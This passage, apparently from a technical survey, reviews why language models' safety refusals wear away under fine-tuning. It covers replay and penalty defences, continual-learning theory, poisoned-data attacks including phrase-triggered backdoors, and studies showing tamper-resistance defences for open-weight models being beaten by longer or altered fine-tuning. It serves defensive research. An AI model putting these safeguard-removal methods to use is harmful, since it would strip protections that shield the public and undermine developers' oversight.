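For a provider who controls the final model, a short replay after fine-tuning seems well worth the little extra training it takes. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to write database queries and compared this kind of replay with protection during training.

| Method | ASR | Task score | Extra GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 15.4% | 99.4 | – |
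| Lisa | 12.0% | 94.3 | 12 minutes |
| Limiting changes to the first tokens | 3.3% | 98.5 | 15 minutes |
| One refusal afterwards | 0.0% | 99.4 | about 1 minute |

A low attack success rate (ASR) immediately after repair doesn't show how long the repair will last. The Llama model briefly trained on 256 extra safety examples had an ASR of zero, but after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples it was less safe than the original model, and the gap was wider with LoRA. A provider who repairs a model this way should expect to repeat the repair after every later round of fine-tuning. Someone who receives the weights and trains them further may not repeat it.

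Long fine-tuning could also cause damage that a short repair can't undo. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained the language model OLMo 2 1B on facts about invented people. Its recall of older facts collapsed, recovered as the same training continued, and then slowly declined. Removing the single largest direction from each weight matrix's change mostly eliminated the collapse, while removing a random direction had no effect. They conclude that a shared shift had hidden all the old facts at once, while smaller changes gradually degraded individual ones.

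Nobody has shown that refusals behave like this. If they do, ten examples might undo the shared shift and restore the common refusals, while refusals of rarer kinds of request stay lost. An average attack success rate over a few hundred requests could easily hide that loss, so a provider who relies on repair should test each type of harm separately, along with harmless requests that resemble them. Replay throughout training is more likely to preserve the rare refusals, as long as the buffer contains examples of them.

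## What does continual-learning theory predict about the limits?

Replay has usually preserved refusals better than penalties on the weights have, and continual-learning theory gives a reason to expect the same on other models and datasets. It also helps explain why some harmless data do more damage than others. But most of the theorems concern linear models or small image classifiers, and several of their more precise predictions fail for refusals or remain untested.

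### How much does a method have to remember?

In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) ask what a method would need in order never to forget. For each task, they consider the set of all weights that do the task well enough by a chosen test. An optimal method must keep the weights inside the overlap of these sets after every task, whatever the tasks are. It may store anything between tasks, including old examples, Fisher values or whole copies of earlier models.

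They prove that, under fairly general conditions, such a method needs perfect memory. It must store enough to reconstruct at least one solution from every group of equally good solutions that the earlier tasks still allow. Storing a single good solution isn't enough, because the next task may rule it out.

A model with one weight shows why this counts against penalties. Suppose the model refuses properly whenever the weight is between 2 and 10, and safety training stopped at 3. EWC stores only the 3 and a penalty strength. Its penalty is 25 times that strength for a harmless move to 8, but only 4 times that strength for a move to 1, which breaks the refusals. Two stored examples, one that fails below 2 and one that fails above 10, would recover the whole safe range. Knoblauch and colleagues make the general point that a penalty relies on a strong and usually wrong assumption about the shape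 of the overlap.

The prediction fits the evidence on refusals, where EWC did far worse than the methods that used stored examples. But the requirement of perfect memory looks much too strict, since dark experience replay (DER) still protected refusals well with only 50 stored examples in tests by Alssum and colleagues. The theorem covers the worst possible sequence of tasks, whereas a provider has one old behaviour to protect, and a few examples seem to specify most of it.

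A provider can also come close to perfect memory by keeping a copy of the original model, as SafeGrad does. The copy will give the old answer to any request, but the provider needs another way to decide which requests to check and which departures from the old answers would be harmless.

The second theorem is less useful. It states that if the sets of acceptable weights can be any polytope (a flat-sided shape), optimal continual learning is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. The paper's example is a linear model that must keep its error on every example below a limit, but this problem seems too easy to support the claim. The limits are linear inequalities, so a method that has kept all its examples can use linear programming to find weights that satisfy them all, or show that none exist, in polynomial time. Training neural networks is hard in the worst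 case anyway, and replay still works.

### Which kind of task sequence is refusal?

*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) sorts continual learning by the information available to the model at test time. In task-incremental learning, each input comes with a task label. In domain-incremental learning, inputs have no task label, but the possible outputs are the same for every task, as when a self-driving car is trained in sun and then in snow. In class-incremental learning, the set of classes grows, and the model must also tell apart classes that never appeared together in training.

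This classification is based on experiments rather than a theorem. The table shows final accuracy on handwritten digits, which a network learned two at a time. The replay methods stored 100 examples of each digit.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 84.3% | 60.1% | 19.9% |
| EWC | 99.1% | 63.0% | 20.6% |
| Learning without Forgetting (LwF) | 99.6% | 71.2% | 21.9% |
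| A-GEM | 98.5% | 87.7% | 65.1% |
| Experience replay | 99.0% | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| All digits together | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% |

Refusal fits the domain-incremental type best. The model's vocabulary stays the same throughout, and its safety training usually included both refusals and helpful answers, so it has already learned to separate the two. Refusal is not task-incremental, because a chat model receives no label showing whether a request calls for its safety training or the customer's fine-tuning.

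Fine-tuning can also resemble class-incremental learning. If a customer fine-tunes a model on chemistry questions, the model has to distinguish dangerous chemistry requests from the customer's harmless ones, though it may never have seen the two together. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that penalties fail in class-incremental learning because they offer no way to compare such classes, whereas replay puts both in the same training run. If this carries over, penalties should protect worst against harmful requests from the customer's own field. A developer could test this by measuring the attack success rate on those requests separately instead of averaging it over all harmful requests.

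The broad prediction for domain-incremental learning, that penalties help a little and replay helps a lot, matches the results of Alssum and colleagues after maths training, but the finer ranking of methods does not. LwF was only moderately better than EWC on digits but came close to replay on refusals. A-GEM nearly matched replay on refusals but barely beat plain training on a harder set of images (20.5% against 18.4%). A pretrained language model uses many of the same features for maths problems and harmful requests, so keeping its internal states steady on one may well keep them steady on the other. A small network that learns digits from scratch has fewer features to share between tasks.

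The first column of the table also suggests a different safeguard, which is to identify the task for each request. Almost any method would then work, and separate components for each task would prevent forgetting altogether. With LoRA, a provider who runs the finished model could do this by switching off the customer's correction whenever a request looks harmful and letting the original model answer. The classifiers of Cao and colleagues suggest that plainly worded harmful requests can be detected. Alssum and colleagues did not include a method of this kind in their comparison.

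### Forgetting as an angle between tasks

Forgetting can be calculated exactly for linear models. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, study a model with more weights than it needs, trained on each task until it fits perfectly. They assume that one set of weights can fit every task, an assumption that poisoned data would violate. Gradient descent moves the weights to the nearest point that fits the new task, and how much the model forgets of the old task depends on the angles between the two tasks' inputs.

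Take a model with two weights that start at zero. The refusal task has the input (1, 0) and the target 1. The customer's task has an input at an angle θ to it, (cos θ, sin θ), with the target cos θ − sin θ. The weights (1, −1) solve both tasks. After safety training, the weights are (1, 0) and the refusal score is exactly 1. Training on the customer's task then moves them to

(1, 0) − sin θ (cos θ, sin θ),

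so the refusal score falls to 1 − sin θ cos θ. If the provider repeats the refusal task and then the customer's task, the remaining error shrinks by a factor of cos² θ each time.

| Angle | Refusal score after one pass | After two passes | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10° | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 80° | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 90° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

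After one pass through two tasks, the loss is highest when the angle θ between them is intermediate. If the shared solution has length at most 1, the average loss over the two tasks after that pass is at most ½ cos² θ sin² θ, which peaks at 1/8 when θ is 45°. With repeated passes, nearly identical tasks become the worst case, because each pass corrects so little of the error.

Forgetting can be far worse over a longer sequence of tasks. Evron and colleagues construct a sequence in which each task is similar to the one before, yet the model ends up forgetting almost everything, even though one set of weights would solve every task. By analogy, many slightly different rounds of fine-tuning could remove a model's refusals even if no single round looks dangerous. In the SafeAnchor experiments, fine-tuning with plain LoRA did steadily reduce safety over five rounds, but this isn't a close test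 because the rounds covered medicine, law, code, finance and science, which aren't slight variations on one another.

The results are more encouraging when the same tasks repeat, in a cycle or at random, because forgetting must then eventually shrink towards zero. A provider who alternates between safety examples and one customer's harmless data should therefore see refusals weaken less each time. Lisa alternates this way, but most of its published tests on film reviews included poisoned data, and none trained to convergence before switching.

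The formula is hard to apply to refusals because it uses the angles between the spaces that the two tasks' inputs occupy, and researchers have mostly reported cosines between gradients. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, random changes to the weights would barely affect refusals. It therefore seems safe to conclude that fine-tuning that weakens refusals is related to safety in this sense, whether the connection exists from the start or curvature creates it later.

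### Are harmless instructions the worst kind of similar?

Other researchers have found the same peak at intermediate similarity. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained image classifiers on pairs of tasks. They found that forgetting came mainly from the layers nearest the output, and that resetting those layers to their earlier weights recovered much of the old accuracy. This led them to a simple model in which only the last layer learns the second task. For one training step of size η, the old output f at an input x changes by at most

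|Δf(x)| ≤ η ‖Θ(x)‖ ‖∂L/∂f‖.

Here Θ(x) measures how much the features of x overlap with those of the new examples, and ∂L/∂f measures how wrong the model is on those examples. If the features don't overlap, training on the new examples doesn't change the model's output on x. If the two tasks are identical, the model is already right, so ∂L/∂f is close to zero. The risk of forgetting is greatest between these extremes, when the features overlap but the model still makes large errors on the new examples.

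Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, reached the same result with equations that track the error of a two-layer network during training. However, their network had a separate output layer for each task, so it always received the task's identity, which a chat model does not.

The bound suggests that harmless data could weaken refusals through two factors. The first should be large for Alpaca, whose general instructions resemble the harmful test requests in form, and smaller for school maths. Cao and colleagues' results fit this prediction, since Alpaca did far more damage than maths. But Alssum and colleagues found that a freshly aligned model lost more refusals after training on maths than on code or film reviews, so similarity is not the whole explanation.

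The second factor has better support. Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite Alpaca's answers in its own words. The requests stayed the same, but the model had less to correct, and it kept far more of its refusals. The short-answer examples that Bach and colleagues found so damaging also pair ordinary questions with answers that the aligned model would not have written.

Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, separates the two factors more cleanly, using a linear model whose inputs and answers both come from a few hidden variables. Let a be the similarity of the two tasks' input features and b the similarity of the mappings from hidden variables to answers. Averaged over random tasks, the model retains

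1 − a²(a² − 2ab + 1)

of what it learned on the first task. A value of 1 means no forgetting, 0 means that the model is as bad as before it learned the task, and a negative value means that it is worse.

| Input similarity (a) | Same answers (b = 1) | Partly similar (b = 0.5) | Unrelated (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.26 | −0.47 |
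| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

The peak at intermediate similarity appears only in the first column, and the damage there is just 6%. When the answers differ substantially, more familiar inputs do much more damage. Harmless instruction data are therefore probably dangerous because they pair familiar requests with unfamiliar answers, not because they are moderately similar to the safety data. This is an inference from a linear model, but researchers could check it by comparing the language model's internal states for customer requests and harmful requests, and by measuring how improbable the customer's answers are under the language model.

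Similarity also depends on what the model has learned to distinguish. When Ramasesh and colleagues trained a classifier on two kinds of object, a second task with animals caused more forgetting than one with other objects. When the first task included both animals and objects, later training on objects mainly caused forgetting of the object classes. Adding a miscellaneous third class to the first task also reduced forgetting by encouraging the network to represent new images differently. This suggests that including harmless look-alikes in safety training might make refusals more durable as well as reduce over-refusal. The studies of look-alikes described earlier measured only over-refusal and ASR, not how well refusals survived later harmless fine-tuning.

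Hiratani also analysed two remedies. In a model with many spare weights, training only a random subset of the weights on each task made no difference to retention. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that freezing weights failed, though they froze the ones that mattered most for safety. A penalty using the full Fisher matrix gave perfect retention however similar the tasks were, but the diagonal version used in EWC was much less reliable.

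That second result would be very good for refusals, but it may not carry over to them. In linear regression, the loss is exactly quadratic and the Fisher matrix depends only on the inputs, so it doesn't shrink as the model grows confident or go out of date as the weights move, as it does with refusals. Even in a small nonlinear network trained on digits, the advantage narrowed, and the diagonal penalty came much closer to a fuller version than to a penalty that treats all weights equally.

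### Do models spring back towards pretraining?

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation for fragile refusals. They argue that models are elastic, meaning that further training pulls them back towards what they learned in pretraining, because there is so much more pretraining data than alignment data.

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a way of compressing text. A token that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with p = 0.5 takes 1 bit and one with p = 0.01 takes about 6.6. Training that lowers the loss also shortens the compressed file. They consider a model of limited size that compresses pretraining data, alignment data and a small new dataset together. They assume that the probabilities of different texts follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with the same parameters in each dataset.

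"Language Models Resist Alignment" proves that if the pretraining data are k times as large as the alignment data, adding new data changes a "normalised compression rate" about k times as fast for the alignment data as for the pretraining data. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. With a trillion tokens of pretraining data and 100 million of alignment data, alignment would deteriorate about 10,000 times as fast as what the model learned in pretraining, by this measure.

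The proof doesn't support that last step. The paper defines the normalised rate as log M − γ, where M is a constant and γ is the compressed length divided by the original length. A higher normalised rate therefore means a shorter file and a better fit. The theorem states that both rates rise as the new dataset grows, but the paper interprets the rise as deterioration. By its own definitions, a little new data should make the model fit the alignment data slightly better. (The proof treats the datasets as independent, so adding a third makes the mixture more even, and on average this helps with the second.)

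The theorem also describes a model fitted to all three datasets at once, whereas fine-tuning uses only the new dataset. A joint fit is closer to complete replay, which should cause the least forgetting.

The case for elasticity therefore depends on the experiments. In one, the team saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning and had each write answers. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). The two directions use different texts, so the loss may have been lower only because the earlier answers were easier to predict.

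In the other, the team trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but lost that safety faster and ended up less safe. The drop was also steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining. The team saw a similar rebound with film reviews when it reversed the order, training on negative examples first and then positive ones. The second dataset always contradicted the first, so these results don't show that harmless data would make a model revert.

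Bach and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on harmless data pulls a chat model back toward its pretrained model. They fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 Dolly examples, chosen in three ways, and measured the KL divergence of each fine-tuned model from the pretrained model and from the original chat model.

| Examples chosen | Qwen2.5-7B: from pretrained, from chat | ASR | Llama-3.1-8B: from pretrained, from chat | ASR |
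|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradients | 0.14, 0.25 | 18.4% | 0.51, 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Random | 0.15, 0.23 | 12.7% | 0.55, 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Mid-sized gradients | 0.18, 0.17 | 5.8% | 0.68, 0.06 | 4.9% |

The less safe a model became, the closer it was to its pretrained version, as elasticity predicts. But people wrote both Dolly's answers and much of the pretraining data, so the style of the new examples may have moved the models in that direction. The gradients support elasticity only weakly. In parts of the last layer, the gradients of the most damaging examples pointed slightly more towards pretraining than the mid-sized ones did (a cosine of 0.119 against 0.104 in Qwen, and 0.104 against 0.102 in Llama), but the middle layers showed no effect.

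Elasticity's more distinctive prediction is that models with more safety training should lose their refusals faster. Guo and colleagues' results on Llama only partly agree. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, with or without LoRA, refusals were more fragile in models that had first been trained on 256 extra safety examples, but models given 10,000 kept their refusals better than those given 256. The amount of safety data therefore can't be the only thing that matters.

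## What happens when the new data are meant to undo the safety training?

Most of this theory assumes that one set of weights can do well on both the old and new tasks. Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, describe the field's goal as a single model that works well on every task it has learned.

Harmful examples can make it impossible for a model to fit both the safety data and the customer's data. If the same request appears with a refusal in the safety data and a compliant answer in the customer's data, no weights can make both answers highly probable. If the requests are merely similar, weights that fit both datasets may exist, but how the model will treat a third request is unpredictable. Alssum and colleagues therefore treat poisoned data as a problem in addition to forgetting.

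### A model with one weight

Suppose a provider fine-tunes on 5,000 customer examples, 500 of them harmful, and mixes in 250 stored refusals. Let a single weight w set the score for refusing any harmful request, so that the model refuses with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The harmless examples don't affect w. Training then minimises

−250 log p − 500 log(1 − p).

The two sides balance when 250(1 − p) = 500p, which gives p = 1/3. The best-fitting model therefore refuses one time in three, for an attack success rate (ASR) of 67%. Longer training only brings the model closer to these rates.

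Replay did far better in practice. With the same numbers of harmful examples and refusals, Alssum and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 5.8% for plain mixing and 2.3% for dark experience replay (DER).

The starting point explains less of this gap than one might expect. An aligned model that refuses 99.9% of the time is far from one in three, and training may stop before it gets there. But while the model is still this confident in refusing, the harmful examples pull w down with a combined force of 500p, or about 500, and the refusals pull it up with a force of only 250(1 − p), or 0.25. Plain fine-tuning from the same start for the same number of epochs raised ASR to 76.7%, so there was enough training to undo the refusals.

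A more important omission is that real requests differ. A network with billions of weights could fit all 750 examples by complying with the 500 harmful requests it saw and refusing the other 250. Its ASR would then depend on how each behaviour generalises to new requests. The refusals had an advantage in this experiment because they came from the safety-training data. The model had already trained on thousands of similar examples, whereas the harmful answers were new to it and came from a different collection.

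Yi and colleagues' experiments were closer to the one-weight model, because the harmful examples, refusals and test requests all came from BeaverTails. The researchers mixed 100 refusals into 1,000 customer examples. Even without refusals, ASR levelled off at about 54%, so the table's second row gives the ASR with mixing as a share of the ASR without it.

| Harmful examples | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
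|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-weight model | 33% | 50% | 60% | 67% | 71% |
| Measured | 9% | 33% | 46% | 60% | 70% |

The one-weight model is much too pessimistic when there are few harmful examples and nearly right when there are many, though the close match may be partly luck. Two harmful examples per refusal gave 60% here and 8% in the experiment with separate collections. The two studies also used different models, tasks and numbers of epochs, but the difference suggests that the proportion of refusals matters most when the harmful examples closely resemble the requests the model will later receive.

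### How poisoned data strain each remedy

A penalty on the weights can hold at one poison ratio and fail at a higher one. In the one-weight model, a refusal probability of 99.9% corresponds to w = 6.9 and a Fisher value of 0.001, so the penalty from elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is (λ/2) × 0.001 × (w − 6.9)². If the fine-tuning loss is an average over the customer's examples, the model ends up refusing this often:

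| Penalty strength λ | 10% harmful | 30% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 3% |
| 10 | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 98% |

At λ = 10, tripling the harmful share of the data changes the model from mostly refusing to mostly complying. A large enough λ keeps it mostly refusing at any poison ratio, because the gradient from each harmful example never exceeds 1 in magnitude, while the gradient from the penalty grows the further w moves. But in a real network, a λ that large would also restrict weights that have to change for the model to learn from the harmless part of the customer's data.

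The same calculation applies to DER, which also penalises a squared distance, in this case between the old and new scores. A DER weight α of 0.05 gives the same results as λ = 100. The DER term is an average over the buffer, so the number of stored refusals doesn't enter the calculation, whereas in plain mixing it determines the balance between refusals and new data. This may be why DER lost so little when Alssum and colleagues shrank its buffer. DER also restricts only the model's answers to stored requests, so a large α should hinder the model less on other requests than a large λ does.

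Projection has a different weakness. It protects only the directions its safety examples reveal. Suppose refusing requests about forged prescriptions depends on one weight and refusing requests about burglary depends on another. If the stored examples cover only prescriptions, the safety gradient is (−1, 0). Harmful examples about burglary might have the gradient (0, 1). The dot product is zero, so gradient surgery detects no conflict and leaves the update unchanged. A fixed subspace estimated from the same examples would also leave out the burglary direction.

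Real refusals probably have more in common than this. In the one-shot repair experiments, the gradient from a single general refusal covered much the same directions as the average gradient over many, so a modest set of safety examples may protect refusals of most common kinds of request. Refusals of unusual requests are less protected, and a customer who wanted to remove one particular refusal would have no reason to choose a common one.

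Replay also depends on which kinds of request the stored examples cover. Stored refusals about prescriptions might generalise to burglary when nothing in the customer's data contradicts them, but they are less likely to if the customer supplies 500 compliant answers about burglary. Poisoned-data tests should therefore report the ASR separately for the kinds of request that the poison covers.

### Poisoning attacks on earlier continual learners

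Researchers had attacked continual-learning methods with bad data well before anyone applied these methods to refusals. Their experiments mostly used small networks that classified handwritten digits, so we can infer little from their numbers about how a modern language model would perform.

In *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) trained a network with EWC on five image tasks, each with the pixels shuffled into a different order. In tasks 2 to 5, they put a small grey square in the corner of 1% of the training images and gave those images the false label 0. After training, the network still classified 98.0% of ordinary task 1 images correctly. When half of the test images carried the square, accuracy was 68.6%, which implies about 39% on the marked images.

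The network could still do task 1, although the paper calls this forgetting. The network had also learned that the square usually means 0, which is a backdoor. The equivalent for refusals would be a model that declines harmful requests unless they contain a certain phrase, and an ordinary ASR test would not detect that backdoor.

Umer and colleagues also argue that EWC makes such attacks worse because it preserves false lessons as well as true ones. That is plausible, but their experiments don't test it, because the poisoning always continued into the last task and the network never had a chance to forget the false lesson.

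Umer and Polikar (2021), in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, extended the attack to generative replay, in which a second network produces imitations of old examples for the classifier to train on. They replaced the square with a frame too faint for people to see, and added it to every test image from task 1 except the zeros. All five methods they tested on rotated digits scored near 10% on task 1, the same as a network that always predicts 0. Accuracy on the other tasks changed by at most about one percentage point.

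Han and colleagues caused something closer to real forgetting. They slightly altered the images in the fifth task, kept the correct labels, and then tested the network on clean images from the first task. After this attack, a network trained with EWC scored 60% on the first task, compared with 81% for an unprotected network trained on clean data. With random noise instead of the designed alterations, the EWC network scored 87%. However, the attacker had the trained network and data from every task, far more than the customer of a fine-tuning service has.

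In *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler (2023) used the closest match to harmful fine-tuning examples. They took images from the first task, gave them wrong labels, and added them to the fourth and fifth tasks. This trained the network on a familiar kind of input with a contradictory answer, much as a customer trains a model by uploading harmful requests with compliant answers. The table compares accuracy on the first task in the three most recent studies.

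| Study and attack | Method | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umer and Polikar: 1% marked images | EWC | 88% | 10% |
| | Generative replay | 96% | 12% |
| Han and colleagues: altered images | EWC | 90% | 60% |
| | Synaptic intelligence | 91% | 52% |
| Liu and Ditzler: 1% wrong labels | EWC | 63% | 61% |
| | Generative replay | 93% | 50% |
| Liu and Ditzler: 5% wrong labels | EWC | 63% | 33% |
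| | Generative replay | 93% | 17% |

Generative replay lost 44 points when 1% of the new data had wrong labels, which is surprising given how little weight those labels had. By the fifth task, the method gives the new data a fifth of the weight and replay the other four-fifths. If the replay covers the four earlier tasks evenly, correct examples of the first task get 20% of the weight and the wrongly labeled ones get 0.2%. With those weights, the one-weight model would predict an error rate of about 1%.

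Two features of generative replay may explain the difference. The replayed images were generated, while the mislabelled images and the test images were real, so the network could have learned one answer for generated images and another for real ones. The method also labels its replayed images with the latest version of the classifier, so any damage from the fourth task would have passed into the labels for the fifth.

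This is another reason to take the answers in self-generated safety data from the original model, and a reason to make the requests resemble those that people really send. Replay was less fragile on small colour photographs than on digits: the same 1% of wrong labels lowered accuracy on the first task only from 78% to 77%.

### When the provider runs the training

The closest later work on language models is the poisoned fine-tuning tests from earlier sections, which had much better results. DER kept the attack success rate at 4.8% when 30% of the data was harmful, and SafeGrad kept it at 4.2% when 25% was. A provider who runs the training can therefore preserve refusals even when part of the data contradicts them.

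Safety training can survive fine-tuning on poisoned data partly because the provider doesn't want the model to learn everything in the upload. A method for ordinary continual learning should learn all of the new task, but with poisoned data it should learn only the harmless part, which is all the task score measures. No model can both learn all of the poisoned data and stay safe, but this is less of an obstacle as long as the safeguard can separate the harmful influence from the useful one.

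The conflict between the gradients can help defend against data meant to undo the safety training. Yi and colleagues found that at a poison ratio of 0.25, the gradient on the customer's data opposed the safety gradient throughout training, so SafeGrad always had a conflicting component to remove.

A provider who also serves the finished model can add a safeguard when serving it. Yi and colleagues compared SafeGrad with two such methods, PTST and BESA. PTST leaves the safety instructions out of the prompt during fine-tuning and restores them when people use the model. BESA adds a secret marker to the stored safety examples and later to every user's request. This is a backdoor like those of Umer and Polikar, except that it switches refusals on.

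With a quarter of the data harmful, the attack success rate (ASR) was 19.7% with PTST, 22.5% with BESA and 37.5% with plain mixing. BESA's ASR varied more across models, averaging 6% on Llama-3-8B and 42% on Qwen2.5-7B over the five poison ratios, while PTST's stayed between 10% and 16% on all three models. PTST also needs no safety examples during training, so it would be easy to add to replay, though it is unclear how well the two would work together.

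The main weakness of all these tests is that nobody designed the poison to defeat the safeguard. Both research groups took ready-made harmful examples from a public collection, whereas Han and colleagues and Liu and Ditzler designed some of their poison for the network under attack. A customer who knew that a provider used DER or SafeGrad might design poison to defeat it. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, also note that customers can hide harmful intent in data that look harmless enough to pass a provider's filters. Low ASRs on ordinary poison are therefore good evidence that a safeguard works against careless or unsophisticated customers, but weaker evidence that it works against determined ones.

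### When someone else holds the weights

These methods don't help once an outsider has the weights. Hossain and colleagues divide safeguards into those that developers apply during safety training, those that act during later fine-tuning, and those that repair the model afterwards. The last two need someone who controls the fine-tuning and wants the model to stay safe. An outsider can leave out EWC, DER, Lisa, SafeGrad or SafeAnchor, and catastrophic forgetting then helps them undo the safety training.

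Developers also lose the controls outside the model once anyone can download its weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that they can't restrict access to those weights, or check the requests and answers of a model running on someone else's computer. The only remaining safeguards are those built into the weights.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented TAR, a method that simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives them. The paper reported resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in tests with 28 attacks, and concluded that progress on the problem was "tractable".

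Later the same year, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested TAR and an earlier method, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. RepNoise tries to turn the model's internal states for harmful requests into random noise. Its original tests always presented the fine-tuning data in the same order. When Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled the data and repeated the run with different random seeds, RepNoise failed in some runs. TAR also failed after small changes to the test, such as a different training schedule.

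Qi and colleagues concluded that even measuring durability is difficult, and that developers should state exactly which attacks a safeguard resists. They compared this to the ratings for household safes, such as one certifying that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A safeguard with such a rating could still be worth having because it makes an attack harder, but it would be a mistake to treat it as permanent.

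Newer defences have not helped much. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. They used nine kinds of tampering, tried 40 settings for each, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they would be for the harmful request. To exclude models that had become incoherent, they counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a broad knowledge test by at most a tenth. Every model, defended or not, scored above 0.74 under at least one of these attacks.

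This is a worst-case result, since the researchers kept the most successful setting for each model. That is the right standard for a public release, because one successful attacker is enough to share the altered weights. The result is weaker evidence of how often a casual user would remove the safeguards by accident.

### Do the newer defences at least slow an attacker down?

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) found the same limitation in all fifteen defences it examined. Each prepares the model for a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated fine-tuning run, but the attacker decides how long to train. FRPO was not among the fifteen but has a similar limitation, since it protects the model against changes up to a set size.

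They then built six of the defences into each of four models and continued one harmful fine-tuning run for three epochs at each of three learning rates. All 72 defended runs ended with a model more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.37 on the same 0-to-1 scale. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

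The count of 72 out of 72 includes a run in which the score rose by only 0.022, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds. The comparison with undefended models is more informative and shows some real differences. A defence called VAA, which trains the model to keep refusing under small changes to its weights, kept the score on Zephyr-7B below 0.07 throughout. But the defended Zephyr was much less capable to begin with. It answered 42.5% of general questions correctly, compared with 66.4% for the undefended version.

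On Qwen3-8B, VAA didn't prevent the rise in harmfulness, but the model's general score fell from 45.5% to 25.5% during the attack. Much of that test consisted of four-option questions, on which guessing scores about 25%, so the model had lost most of its measurable ability and would have been of little use to an attacker. Other defended models kept their abilities or improved. Llama-2 with Vaccine, for example, rose from 0.01 to 0.39 in harmfulness and from 45.1% to 53.7% in general score.

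In most runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over about the same part of training as in the undefended model, so the delay was often short. Zloczower and colleagues used one random seed per run and a single dataset, and their attack lasted only three epochs. A longer one might have defeated VAA on Zephyr too. Their results fit a wider pattern that Hossain and colleagues describe, in which developers often report that their defences resist thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best methods last for several hundred.

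### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

A different approach is to rely less on refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. An attacker who removes the refusals would still have to teach the model the missing knowledge, which usually takes far more data than removing refusals does.

*tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the biggest advance so far. It reports that a few steps of fine-tuning undo ordinary refusal training, hundreds undo TAR, and filtered models last longer still. It still describes the remaining barriers as "frighteningly low", and says that if an attacker has an AI model that can do the engineering work, tamper resistance mostly just raises the attacker's costs.

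Filtering also prevents only some of the harms that refusals are meant to prevent. It suits dangers that depend on specialised knowledge, such as biological weapons, because developers can identify the relevant texts and remove them without much loss. Writing a threatening letter or a fraudulent email takes no specialised knowledge, and a filter that removed everything a model needs for the task would also leave it unable to write ordinary letters and emails.
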